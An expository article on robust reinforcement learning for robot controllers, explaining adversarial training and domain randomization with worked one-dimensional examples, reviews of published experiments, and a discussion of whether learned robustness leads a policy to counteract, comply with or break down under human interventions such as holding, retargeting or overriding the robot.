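# What robustness policies acquire from adversarial training and domain randomization, and whether it extends to human intervention

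## Policies, disturbances and the ways a person can intervene

Robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains controllers, most often for robots, to keep working when conditions differ from those of training. Two of its best-known methods alter the simulator the controller learns in. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed training the controller alongside an adversary, a second learner that pushes the robot and earns reward when the robot fails. The other method, domain randomization, randomly varies simulator properties such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays; *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reviews it. Both methods aim to produce controllers that keep doing their task despite shoves, heavier loads and slippery floors. It is less clear what such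 a controller has learned, and whether it carries over when a person interferes with the robot on purpose.

One of the bodies Pinto and colleagues used is Walker2D, a simulated two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. Its legs and torso are made up of seven rigid links, and it has six motorised joints. While it learns to walk, the adversary applies a force to each foot, and the walker learns to keep going. Suppose that after training, a person wants the walker to stop. She might take hold of its torso, set its target speed to zero, or switch off its motors. Training exposed the walker to many forces on its feet but to none of these interventions. It might push on against her hand as it did against the adversary, give way, or fall over.

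### States, actions, rewards and frozen policies

Reinforcement learning treats control as a loop that runs in discrete time steps. At step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, which for Walker2D consists of 17 numbers, its joint angles and velocities. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps the state to an action $a_t$, here the commands to the six joints. The rule may involve chance: Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define $\pi(a \mid s)$ as the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The physics then produces the next state, and a reward function scores the step with a number $R_t$. One run of the loop, from a starting state to a last step or an early end such as a fall, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count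 for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one.

Outside a simulator, the policy rarely has access to the full state. It works from sensor observations, often including a short history of them. *CompliantBot* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to give way on contact, also gives the policy a command, either a reference motion or a target velocity. A person can change this command while the policy runs, which makes it a goal input. Walker2D has no goal input. The 17 numbers it observes describe only the body, and its goal of walking forward exists only in the reward used to train the policy. Setting a new target speed, one of the three things the person might try, is therefore possible only if the designers built an input for it.

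Training adjusts the policy's parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, to raise the expected return. This takes a great deal of data, which Muratore and colleagues note a simulator produces faster, more cheaply and more safely than a physical robot. Engineers then transfer the policy to the robot, where the parameters commonly stay fixed. A frozen policy still maps inputs to actions, but it no longer learns or uses the reward. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) sets aside attacks on the reward, noting that the reward function does not directly affect a policy's performance at evaluation time. If a walking robot with a frozen policy pushes against a person's hand, it is applying a mapping that earned reward in simulation, and the push itself earns none. The robot's behaviour can still change from moment to moment.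 If the policy's input includes a history, it may respond to the same posture differently before and after a shove.

### A one-dimensional example

A system with a single number for its state makes these relations easy to compute. Its position $x$ moves at each step to $x + u + w$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t .$$

Here $u$ is the action and $w$ is the disturbance, an influence on the motion that the policy did not choose. The policy has a target $r$ and applies $u = -k(x - r)$, where $k$ sets how strongly it corrects. Write $e = x - r$ for the error. Substituting the policy into the equation of motion gives

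$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + w_t .$$

With $k = 0.5$ and no disturbance, the error halves at each step. If the system starts at $x = 0$ with the target at $r = 10$, it moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. A single shove of $w = 4$ adds 4 to the error once, and the policy then halves the new error in the same way. The policy is affected by $w$ only through the resulting position. Control theorists use the same system as a test case. *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025) works through a scalar example with the same equation of motion.

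### The best average and the best worst case

Ordinary training maximises the expected return under one fixed set of physical laws. Robust training considers many, and it needs some way to combine the results. Let $\xi$ stand for the simulator's physical parameters, $p(\xi)$ for the distribution from which training draws them, and $J(\pi, \xi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under parameters $\xi$. Domain randomization looks for the best average:

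$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big].$$

The alternative is to fix a set $\mathcal{W}$ of permitted disturbances and look for the policy that does best against the most damaging member of the set:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; J(\pi, w).$$

The two objectives can favour different policies. For example, a fast gait might earn a return of 100 on nine floors out of ten and 0 on the tenth, which is icy, while a cautious gait earns 70 on all ten. The fast gait has the higher average return, 90 against 70, but the cautious gait has the higher worst-case return, 70 against 0.

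Pinto and colleagues rejected the plain average because it assumes that the designer knows the distribution of conditions, and because they thought many of the policies it produces would fail in a different environment. They started instead from conditional value at risk, a compromise that averages over only the worst fraction of cases. In their method, a learned adversary looks for those cases, and its available force determines how bad they get. If the adversary has no force, training is ordinary. A very strong adversary makes learning unstable, and in the extreme it can always prevent the robot from doing its task, so the designer has to choose a bound in between.

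Random physics and an adversary's forces also differ in timing. Muratore and colleagues report that most researchers redraw the physical parameters once per episode, because redrawing them at every step would greatly increase the variance and usually means rebuilding the simulation each time. A policy trained under random physics therefore usually faces unknown parameters that stay fixed throughout an episode, whereas an adversary's forces can change from step to step.

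Adversarial training and domain randomization each have a perturbation family, the set of disturbances or physical variations that training could produce, with their type and bounds. Chi and colleagues give a standard form for the worst case. The family contains every transition rule (a law for how states follow one another) within a distance $\sigma$ of a nominal rule, and a policy's robust value is its lowest value under any rule in that set. There is no guarantee for rules farther than $\sigma$ from the nominal one. The policy may still do well under them, but that has to be tested by experiment.

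The form of a bound matters as well as its size. Rawlings and Mannini compare a limit on the disturbance at each step, such as $|w_t| \le 1$, with a limit on its total energy, such as $\sum_t w_t^2 \le 1$. The per-step limit lets an opponent push at full strength for the whole episode, while the energy limit is used up after one step at full strength. A person who leans gently on a robot for a minute could stay well within the per-step limit but far exceed the energy limit.

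The worst-case objective comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, state the problem as designing controllers that perform acceptably for a whole family of systems, under various inputs and disturbances. James and Baras (1995), in *Robust H∞ Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Systems*, trace the modern theory to George Zames and describe the task as a game "with nature acting as a malicious opponent". Rawlings and Mannini point out that Soviet and Western researchers had already studied the same problem in the 1960s, in a different mathematical form. Because the disturbances are not known in advance, the controller has to limit the energy of the error relative to the energy of any disturbance: $\sum |z_{t+1}|^2 \le g^2 \sum |w_t|^2 + c$, where $z$ is the error, $w$ is the disturbance,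 $g$ is the limit on amplification and $c$ allows for the starting state. The one-dimensional system with $k = 0.5$ satisfies this with $g = 2$. A shove of size 1 leaves errors of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2, so the error energy due to any series of shoves is at most $2^2$ times the energy of the shoves.

Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to learned policies by pairing an "actor" that looks for the best control with a "disturber" that looks for the worst disturbance. They also treated errors in the model as disturbances, so a pendulum heavier than its model counts as the modelled one with an extra force on it. After learning to swing up a simulated 1 kg pendulum, their controller could also swing up a 3 kg one with thirty times the friction, which a standard learner could not. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for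 Disturbance Attenuation*, apply the same game to a quadrotor drone.

### Where an intervention enters the loop

Shoving is only one way to interfere with a robot. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust learning, identifies where disruptions can occur within a single time step. One disruptor may alter the state and reward that the environment produces before they reach the policy. Another may alter the policy's action before it reaches the environment. The environment's own dynamics may also have changed, which affects the state it moves to next. A person can intervene at each of these points and at some outside the time step.

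| Entry point | What a person might do to a walking robot | The same act in the one-dimensional example |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the body | Hold it by the torso | $w$ takes a value that she chooses |
| Physical parameters | Strap a weight to its back | The same $u$ moves $x$ less far, say $x + 0.8u + w$ |
| Observation | Cover or mislead a sensor | The policy receives a false value of $x$ |
| Goal input | Set the target speed to zero | $r$ changes |
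| Action override | Replace the motor commands with zeros | $u = 0$, whatever the policy computed |
| End of the episode | Stop the run | No further $x$ follows |
| Retraining | Change the reward and train again | $k$ changes, or the whole rule does |

In *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of 17 robust learning algorithms, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly sort deployment problems into shifts in observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, delays and the meaning of the task. They caution that robustness to one shift does not necessarily extend to the others or to combinations. An intervention often combines several shifts. For example, a hand on the robot's torso exerts a force, adds inertia and may cover a sensor.

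Forces and changed parameters reach the policy through their effects on the body, and its commands still reach the motors, so it can respond at the next step. Pinto and colleagues treated forces and changed parameters as interchangeable, since higher friction, for instance, amounts to extra forces at the contact points against the direction of motion. A false observation leaves the body where it was and makes only the policy's information wrong. Nakanishi and colleagues let an adversary shift each component of the observed state by at most a fixed amount $\epsilon$. They illustrate the effect with a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wide one over a valley. The short bridge may be the better choice with a clear view, but the wide one is better in fog. Robustness to false observations can therefore change the whole plan, not just speed up recovery from each slip.

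A goal input is meant to change the policy's behaviour, so a policy that smoothed over a new target as it smooths over sensor noise would be robust but useless. An action override leaves the policy running but disconnects it from the motors. The policy cannot counteract the override while it lasts, but it can affect what happens before and after. Once the episode ends, the policy has no more actions to choose. The reward matters again only during retraining, because that is the only intervention that changes the policy's parameters.

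### Counteracting, complying and breaking down

A policy counteracts an intervention when its behaviour reduces the intervention's effect on the task. It complies when its behaviour lets the intervention have the effect the person intended, with the robot still under control. It breaks down when it does neither and the robot falls or thrashes about instead. Counteraction in this sense implies nothing about what the policy represents. For example, the rule $u = -k(x - r)$ counteracts a hand that holds $x$ away from $r$, although it responds only to position.

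Training objectives strongly influence which of these occurs. Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoftMimic* that rewarding a humanoid for following the same motion through random pushes encourages it to be "as stiff as possible". In simulation, the hands of their stiff baseline robot behaved like springs with a stiffness of about 550 newtons per metre, so a steady pull of 20 newtons would move a hand by less than 4 centimetres. Their method rewards the robot for giving way in proportion to the force. At a stiffness setting of 100 newtons per metre, the target displacement for the same pull is 20 centimetres.

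A single policy can also respond differently to the same intervention depending on its strength. In *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025), a baseline humanoid stays almost stationary under a horizontal pull, while a policy trained for joint carrying only adjusts its balance until the pull exceeds 15 newtons, then begins to follow. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested walking policies trained with pushes of up to 150 newtons. When a push of 190 newtons, beyond their training range, came from the front left, the baseline policies fell, but one policy that could also adjust the stiffness of its legs recovered.

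When a person wants a robot to stop, a breakdown is easy to mistake for compliance, because a fallen robot has stopped. Yielding to a force can also mislead. The objective in CompliantBot is for the robot to deviate from its task during physical contact and resume it once the force is gone. Someone who pulls such a robot aside to make room will get what she wants, but if she meant to end its walk, it will start walking again when she lets go.

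## The case that learned adversarial forces give general robustness

A designer who trains a robot in simulation cannot foresee every way the real world will differ. Pinto and colleagues considered training on combinations of the physical parameters that might change, but judged it infeasible to cover them all. They instead treated such differences as extra forces, as H-infinity control does. For example, if Walker2D learns to walk on carpet and then has to walk on ice, its feet slide further than they did in training, much as they would if something were pushing them along the carpet. Pinto and colleagues hypothesised that a policy able to withstand all disturbances would also withstand such differences between training and test.

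If the hypothesis behind robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) is right, training a policy against forces alone can protect it from many changes that the simulator never contained. The hypothesis would also be relevant when a person grabs the robot, since her hand exerts a force too. There are far too many possible disturbances to sample them all, so RARL uses an adversary to search for damaging ones. Pinto and colleagues call the policy that does the task the protagonist.

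### Why the adversary has to learn

Random pushes seldom hit a policy when it is most vulnerable. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) point out that ordinary sampling rarely produces dangerous runs. The average return can stay high even if each failure carries a large penalty, so training does little to prevent failures.

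A fixed disturbance has a different drawback: the protagonist can learn its pattern. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a constant force of $w = 1$ acts throughout training. Under the original rule, $u = -0.5(x - r)$, the position settles 2 units beyond the target. The protagonist can learn to remove this error by subtracting 1 from every action. But under this new rule, the position settles 2 units short of the target if the force disappears, and 4 units short if it reverses.

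If the protagonist learns to lean into a push from one side, a learned adversary can get more reward by pushing from the other. Pinto and colleagues compare this to hard-example mining, which trains a model on the cases it gets wrong. Raising the limit on the adversary's force concentrates training on a smaller fraction of possible runs, with worse outcomes for the protagonist.

The designer also chooses where the adversary can push. Pinto and colleagues preferred to aim the forces at weak points of the protagonist's body rather than give the adversary the same controls as the protagonist, which would be like a driving student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They note that a simulated adversary could also suddenly change the friction or the robot's mass, but the adversaries in their experiments only applied forces.

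### The training procedure

At each time step both learners observe the same state $s_t$. The protagonist chooses an action $a^1_t$ from its policy $\mu$, and the adversary chooses forces $a^2_t$ from its policy $\nu$. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward $r$. The protagonist receives $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, which makes the game zero-sum. The aim is to find

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big].$$

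A solution is an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither learner can do better by changing its own policy alone. The cost of computing one exactly grows exponentially with the size of the action spaces, so Pinto and colleagues approximate it by training the two in turn:

1. Set the parameters of both policies at random.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and run episodes in which both act. Update the protagonist to raise its return, and repeat for a set number of updates.
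3. Hold the protagonist fixed and run new episodes. Update the adversary to lower the same return, again for a set number of updates.
4. Go back to step 2 until the policies stop changing or the planned number of rounds is complete.

The updates use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. Each policy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Alternating the updates is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. According to *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar showed in 2020 that RARL cannot guarantee stable or convergent training even for linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest in control theory.

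Pinto and colleagues compared the method with a baseline, TRPO without an adversary, on five simulated bodies. The table gives the return of each method's best policy, tested without disturbance.

| Body | What the adversary pushes | Best baseline policy | Best RARL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a pole balanced on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
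| Swimmer, three links in a viscous fluid | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper, a single leg with a torso | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2D, a two-legged walker | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

### What the original experiments found

Comparing only the best policies is not enough, because the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on chance. Pinto and colleagues therefore trained 50 policies for each task from different random starting points. On the four harder tasks, the average return across these policies was higher with RARL than with the baseline, even though the test involved no disturbance. On Hopper, RARL's best policy scored slightly below the baseline's, but its results varied much less between training runs.

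Pinto and colleagues tested robustness by freezing each protagonist and training a new adversary against it. The RARL policies again did better than the baseline. The researchers attribute this to the policies having trained against similar adversaries, so the result concerns disturbances like those seen in training.

The tests with altered mass and friction bear more directly on the hypothesis. Training used a single standard value for each. At test time the researchers changed the pole's mass in InvertedPendulum, and the torso's mass and the friction in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. Return fell less for the RARL policies than for the baseline as conditions moved further from those in training. The researchers also varied mass and friction together in Hopper and HalfCheetah, and RARL earned significantly higher returns for most combinations. The RARL policies had acquired some robustness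 to changes that training never included.

The adversaries' behaviour helps to explain how training against them improves robustness. When the cart in InvertedPendulum stood still with the pole tilted, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to stay under the pole, which could carry it out of bounds. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the protagonist could have steadied the pole by slowing the cart.

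The Hopper adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air. Once the foot touched the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduced friction because the foot pressed less firmly on the floor. The Hopper was in effect trained on slippery floors, although the simulator's friction coefficient never changed.

### What a limited force can imitate

The equivalence between model errors and forces is exact only if the force can take whatever value the error requires. In the one-dimensional example, strapping a weight to the system reduced the effect of each action by a fifth. The same motion results from an extra force on the original system:

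$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.8\,u_t = x_t + u_t + w_t, \quad \text{with } w_t = -0.2\,u_t .$$

If the adversary is limited to $|w_t| \le 1$, it can imitate the weight only when the action is no larger than 5. With $k = 0.5$ and a target 10 units away, the first action is 5 and the imitation needs a force of 1, which is exactly the limit. With a target 20 units away, the first action is 10 and the imitation needs a force of 2, which exceeds it. The perturbation family therefore covers the weight's effect on gentle movements but not on vigorous ones.

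Where the force acts matters too. An extra kilogram in Hopper's torso acts like a downward force there of about 10 newtons when the robot stands still, and more when the torso accelerates upwards. This force loads every joint in the leg. Hopper's adversary cannot reproduce that load because it can push only the foot, and pushing down on a foot that is on the ground presses it into the floor. Hopper's RARL policies still coped better with altered torso mass, so exact imitation cannot fully explain the improvement. The pushes may have knocked the body into many unusual postures during training, and the policy may have learned to recover from them whatever their cause. The experiments do not separate this explanation from others, but if it is correct, robustness could extend to some disturbances that the adversary could not have produced.

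#### A removed actuator

An actuator is a device that moves the body, such as a motor. If the one-dimensional system loses its only actuator, its position no longer responds to the policy's actions:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t = x_t + u_t + w_t, \quad \text{with } w_t = -u_t .$$

To imitate this loss, the adversary must apply a force equal and opposite to every action. With a target 10 units away, cancelling the first action takes a force of 5, well above the limit of 1. Raising the limit does not help, because an adversary that can cancel every action can keep the system still whatever the policy does. All policies then get the same return, so the return gives no basis for choosing between them in training.

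A robot with several motors can sometimes compensate for the loss of one. Walker2D has three motors in each leg, but its adversary can apply only a two-dimensional force to each foot. This force affects the hip, knee and ankle together, in proportions that depend on the leg's posture, so in general it cannot cancel the knee motor's torque without affecting the other joints. Training against foot forces might still produce a gait that works when the knee motor fails, but the equivalence with forces does not guarantee this.

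#### A changed target

Suppose a person moves the target in the one-dimensional example from $r = 10$ to $r = 0$. With $k = 0.5$, every action changes by $-5$. A constant force of $-5$ with the target still at 10 would produce the same path, and the system would settle at 0. A large enough force can therefore imitate the motion that follows a change of target.

The two cases differ in what counts as success. RARL varies the forces but keeps the reward function fixed. If the reward is for staying near 10, a force that drags the system to 0 makes the protagonist fail and earns the adversary a high reward. Training then favours a protagonist that resists, for example by correcting more strongly. With $k = 1$, the same force moves the system only to 5. But a person who sets the target to 0 wants the system to go all the way there. A policy's ability to withstand forces is therefore no evidence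 that it will follow a new goal, even when the force and the new goal would move the body identically. In Ma and colleagues' lane-changing task, the simulator chose the target lane at random for each trial, and the adversary could disturb only the acceleration and steering, not the target.

### Early doubts from a driving simulator

The 2019 study by Ma and colleagues was an early test of RARL beyond the bodies used in the original experiments. A simulated car had to stay in its lane or change lanes on an empty, straight, three-lane road. The adversary could alter the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20 percent of their maximum values.

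Like Pinto and colleagues, they froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. The baseline policy at first earned high rewards without collisions, but its performance dropped rapidly as the adversary improved. The RARL policies earned rewards similar to the baseline's. This result is a more serious problem for RARL than a failure on unfamiliar physics would be, because the new adversary used the same kind of disturbance as the one in training.

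They also changed the car itself. One test limited the change in steering angle to 4.5 degrees per time step, to resemble the slower response of a real test vehicle. Another varied the distances from the car's centre of mass to its axles. Most of the adversarially trained policies did no better than the baseline in these tests, and several were less safe.

Ma and colleagues observed the zero-sum game fail in three ways. Some protagonists became too cautious to drive well. Others failed so often early in training that they never recovered. In other cases the adversary always applied the largest disturbance it could, which made it predictable, and the protagonist overfitted to it.

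Ma and colleagues addressed this by giving the adversary a bonus for staying below its maximum force. Early in training, when a weak push is enough to make the protagonist fail, the adversary does best to push weakly and collect the bonus. As the protagonist improves, the adversary does better to push harder and lose the bonus. They combined this with neural fictitious self-play, in which each learner trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. The combined method had no collisions under the newly trained adversary, and only it performed consistently well across the tests.

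### Training against several adversaries

A year later, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) argued that using a single adversary causes overfitting. In its example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the adversary always chooses the same direction in a given state, the robot can lean into the wind there. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall. Adding random noise to the adversary's choice does not teach the robot that a strong, steady wind could come from either side. If there is little noise, the robot can still predict the wind, and if there is a lot, the gusts cancel out on average.

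They therefore trained each protagonist against a population of adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode. If the protagonist learned to lean north against one adversary, another could exploit this by pushing it north. The adversaries acted on the motor commands rather than on the body. The protagonist's commands ranged from -1 to 1, and an adversary could add between -0.25 and 0.25 to each, so it could weaken a motor running at full command by a quarter but not disable it.

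Vinitsky and colleagues revealed the overfitting by testing protagonists from one training run against adversaries from another. Protagonists trained with one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against those from other runs, even though every adversary had the same powers. Protagonists trained with three adversaries held up against adversaries from other runs. A high return at the end of adversarial training is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the protagonist may have learned to handle only the adversary it trained with.

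They then tested the policies under changed physics. One set of tests applied extreme friction values to different combinations of body parts. The table gives average returns in these tests, including returns for policies trained with randomized mass and friction. Ant is a simulated walking body that Pinto and colleagues did not use.

| Body | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Randomized mass and friction |
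|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Vinitsky and colleagues thought their adversaries probably could not produce any of these conditions, so the improvements are evidence for broad robustness. The size of the improvement varied by body. A single adversary nearly doubled Hopper's return and a population of adversaries more than tripled it, while on Ant a population did about as well as a single adversary. In a second set of tests, which changed torso mass and overall friction, a single adversary slightly reduced Hopper's return, from 1182 to 1094. Randomizing the physics directly gave the best results on two of the three bodies but failed on HalfCheetah, where the policy had specialised in low-friction conditions and did poorly elsewhere.

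Pinto and colleagues had found clearer gains with only one adversary, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that Pinto's carefully chosen force points might explain the difference. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) later partly tested this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, using TRPO and applying forces at specific points, as in the original RARL experiments. They then trained new adversaries to minimise the return of each frozen policy. Under this attack, Hopper's normalised return was 0.42 without adversarial training and 0.54 with one training adversary. HalfCheetah's rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, and Walker2D's fell from 0.36 to 0.34. Well-chosen force points were evidently not enough to make a single adversary reliable.

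Their own method trains a group of adversaries, which they call a herd, and updates the protagonist against the few that currently do it most harm. Averaging over several bad cases keeps one improbable disaster from dominating training. They illustrate this problem with a helicopter controller that sacrifices ordinary performance to prepare for physically impossible conditions. With a herd, normalised returns under attack rose to 0.84 on Hopper, 0.52 on HalfCheetah and 0.68 on Walker2D. Results varied considerably between runs, but the improvement over a single adversary was large on all three tasks.

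Dong and colleagues also proved that, with perfect optimisation, preparing for the worst member of a herd of adversaries leads to the same solutions as preparing for a single worst adversary. On this account, RARL is weak largely because its search finds one damaging disturbance and misses others. Pinto and colleagues' argument can still be defended, since they asked for a policy that withstands every disturbance, and a single learned adversary does not produce one. Even a better search would cover only the disturbances the designer lets the adversary use.

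### Unstable training and human opponents

Hu and colleagues found that RARL did worse than ordinary training at stabilising a simulated quadrotor drone. They counted how many steps each policy kept the drone flying, up to a maximum of 1,000. Under random disturbances, policies trained with PPO, a standard algorithm related to TRPO, averaged 968 steps, and those trained with RARL averaged 738. Under a constant disturbance, the averages were 638 and 313. The figures come from three training runs per method and vary widely between episodes, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Hu and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have overfitted or become stuck in a poor solution.

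Hu and colleagues also ran a pursuit game between two wheeled robots. The learned policy controlled a defender, which had to catch an attacker before it reached its destination. A computer steered the attacker in some games and a person steered it in others. A defender with optimal control could always win from the starting positions they used. The RARL defender caught the computer-controlled attacker in four of seven games and the human-controlled one in two of seven. A defender trained against a population caught them in five and three games, respectively. Hu and colleagues' own method, which calculates near-worst disturbances from a model of the system, caught them in six and four. Every defender did worse against the person, though seven games are too few for firm conclusions. Unlike in the locomotion tasks, the human here was an opponent the policy was supposed to defeat.

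RARL is still used as a baseline, and the 2026 library *RobustRLlib* includes versions based on PPO and TRPO. Unstable training remains a common complaint. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which states a simulated walker visited while learning to run against an adversary. Many were close to failure, with the torso low, the posture poor and almost no forward speed. A protagonist that keeps falling gets little practice at running well. When the researchers weakened the adversary in these risky states, returns rose substantially and varied less between runs. Strengthening it there made training much less stable.

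In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), adversaries introduced errors into a wind farm's sensor readings rather than applying forces, and one training method also appeared to end with the adversary dominating the controller. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that training against forces from a regulated adversary also improved robustness to incorrect masses, most clearly on a double pendulum.

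### "Unforeseen" disturbances in aircraft control

A 2025 study supports RARL more strongly. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues trained controllers to keep a small simulated aircraft on a looping path in strong wind. Their adversary changed six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine the forces and turning moments that the air exerts on the aircraft. Flight data set the limits on the size and speed of these changes. For comparison, they trained other controllers with random changes within the same limits.

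They concluded that adversarially trained controllers can generalise better to unforeseen aerodynamic disturbances. They tested this by training a new adversary against a separate, conventionally designed controller, then using that adversary to disturb all the learned controllers. Because the adversary and the learned controllers had never trained together, the test guards against the overfitting that Vinitsky and colleagues exposed by swapping adversaries.

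After 500 rounds of training, the adversarially trained controllers strayed from the path by an average of 4.21 metres, compared with 4.94 metres for the randomly trained ones (4.76 metres after 100 rounds). The difference was clearer in the largest error on each flight, which averaged 6.46 metres with adversarial training and at least 8.50 metres with random training. Each method produced four controllers per training length, and all four trained adversarially for 500 rounds had a lower average largest error than any randomly trained controller. After 100 rounds, however, adversarial training gave the worst results of all, with an average error of 5.83 metres.

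The test disturbances followed patterns the policy had not seen, but the adversary still acted through the aerodynamic coefficients. The experiment therefore supports robustness to new sequences of a familiar kind of disturbance. It did not include a jammed rudder or a pilot taking over the controls. All the flights were simulated, and Marquis and colleagues caution that their results reflect particular formulations and tuning and should not be taken as general.

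## The case that randomized physics teaches a policy to adapt

A policy can cope with unfamiliar conditions by withstanding them, which is the aim of adversarial training, or by identifying them and adapting. A person who picks up an unlabelled box learns its weight from the first tug and adjusts her effort. Domain randomization may teach a memory-based policy, which keeps a summary of past observations and actions, to do something similar. The policy isn't given the physics of each simulation, so to earn a high return in all of them, it has to infer the physics from how the body responds to its commands. If it learns a general way of doing this, it should also cope with conditions that the designers didn't anticipate.

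### Why memory helps

Suppose that in the one-dimensional example each action moves the system by $b$ times its size, and that $b$ is 0.5 in some simulations and 1.5 in others:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t + w_t .$$

A memoryless policy $u = -k(x - r)$ must use the same $k$ for both values of $b$. The best compromise is $k = 1$, which halves the size of the error at each step in either case. Starting from 0 with the target at 10, the system moves to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 if $b = 0.5$, and to 15, 7.5 and 11.25 if $b = 1.5$. A policy with memory can start with the same action, $u = 10$, and compare the resulting movement with that action. If the system moved by 5, then $b = 0.5$ and a second action of 10 will reach the target. If it moved by 15, then $b = 1.5$ and a second action of about $-3.3$ will reach it.

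If a wiring fault may have reversed the motor, $b$ could be 1 or $-1$, and no single $k$ works for both. The error shrinks only for $k$ between 0 and 2 if $b = 1$, and only for $k$ between $-2$ and 0 if $b = -1$. But a policy with memory can try an action and infer the sign of $b$ from how the system moves. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers similar collections of systems, where no memoryless linear controller can stabilise every member but a controller that uses a short history can.

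A memoryless policy trained on varied physics tends to be cautious. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) gives the example of a drone in a position that would be dangerous if the drone were sluggish. The policy has to take the action that would save a sluggish drone, even if the one it is flying is agile enough to carry on with its task.

### Pushing a puck with unknown physics

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, tested the idea on a physical robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to push a puck to a target on a table, and the policy received the target's position as an input. At each step, the reward was 0 if the puck was close enough to the target and $-1$ otherwise. All training took place in simulation, and the researchers made little effort to match the simulator to the robot. When they sent the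 same commands to both, the simulated and real joints followed visibly different paths.

They randomized 95 parameters. Most kept one value for a whole episode. Among these, the mass of each link in the arm ranged from a quarter of its default to four times the default, the damping of each joint from a fifth of its default to twenty times, and the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5. Sensor noise and the interval between actions varied at every step. The interval was 40 milliseconds plus a random extra, averaging between 1 and 8 milliseconds, that served as a simple imitation of delays in the real controller.

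The policy network had two branches, and later layers combined their outputs. A recurrent branch, which carries an internal memory from step to step, received the current state and the previous action. The other branch received the current state and the target. Peng and colleagues intended the recurrent branch to infer the physics, but they did not specify what it should store. An earlier system by Wenhao Yu and colleagues used a separate network to predict named parameters, such as mass and friction, and pass them to the policy. That approach requires the designer to choose the parameters in advance, based on assumptions about the physics that may not hold in reality. A learned memory can store anything about the system's behaviour that helps with the task. In engineering, working out a system's properties from its behaviour is called system identification, and here it is implicit.

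The table gives success rates on the real arm.

| Policy | What training varied | Success | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | All parameters | 0.89 | 28 |
| Last 8 states and actions as input | All parameters | 0.70 | 20 |
| No memory | All parameters | 0.67 | 12 |
| No memory | Nothing | 0.00 | 10 |
| Recurrent memory | All but the interval between actions | 0.29 | 17 |
| Recurrent memory | All but sensor noise | 0.25 | 12 |
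| Recurrent memory | All but the masses of the arm's links | 0.64 | 22 |
| Recurrent memory | All but puck friction | 0.48 | 27 |

The policy failed completely without randomization and often succeeded with it. Memory seems to have helped too, though the difference between 25 successes in 28 trials with it and 8 in 12 without it could be due to luck. The recurrent policy and the one with a fixed history performed about equally well in simulation (0.91 and 0.87), and a clear gap appeared only on the real robot.

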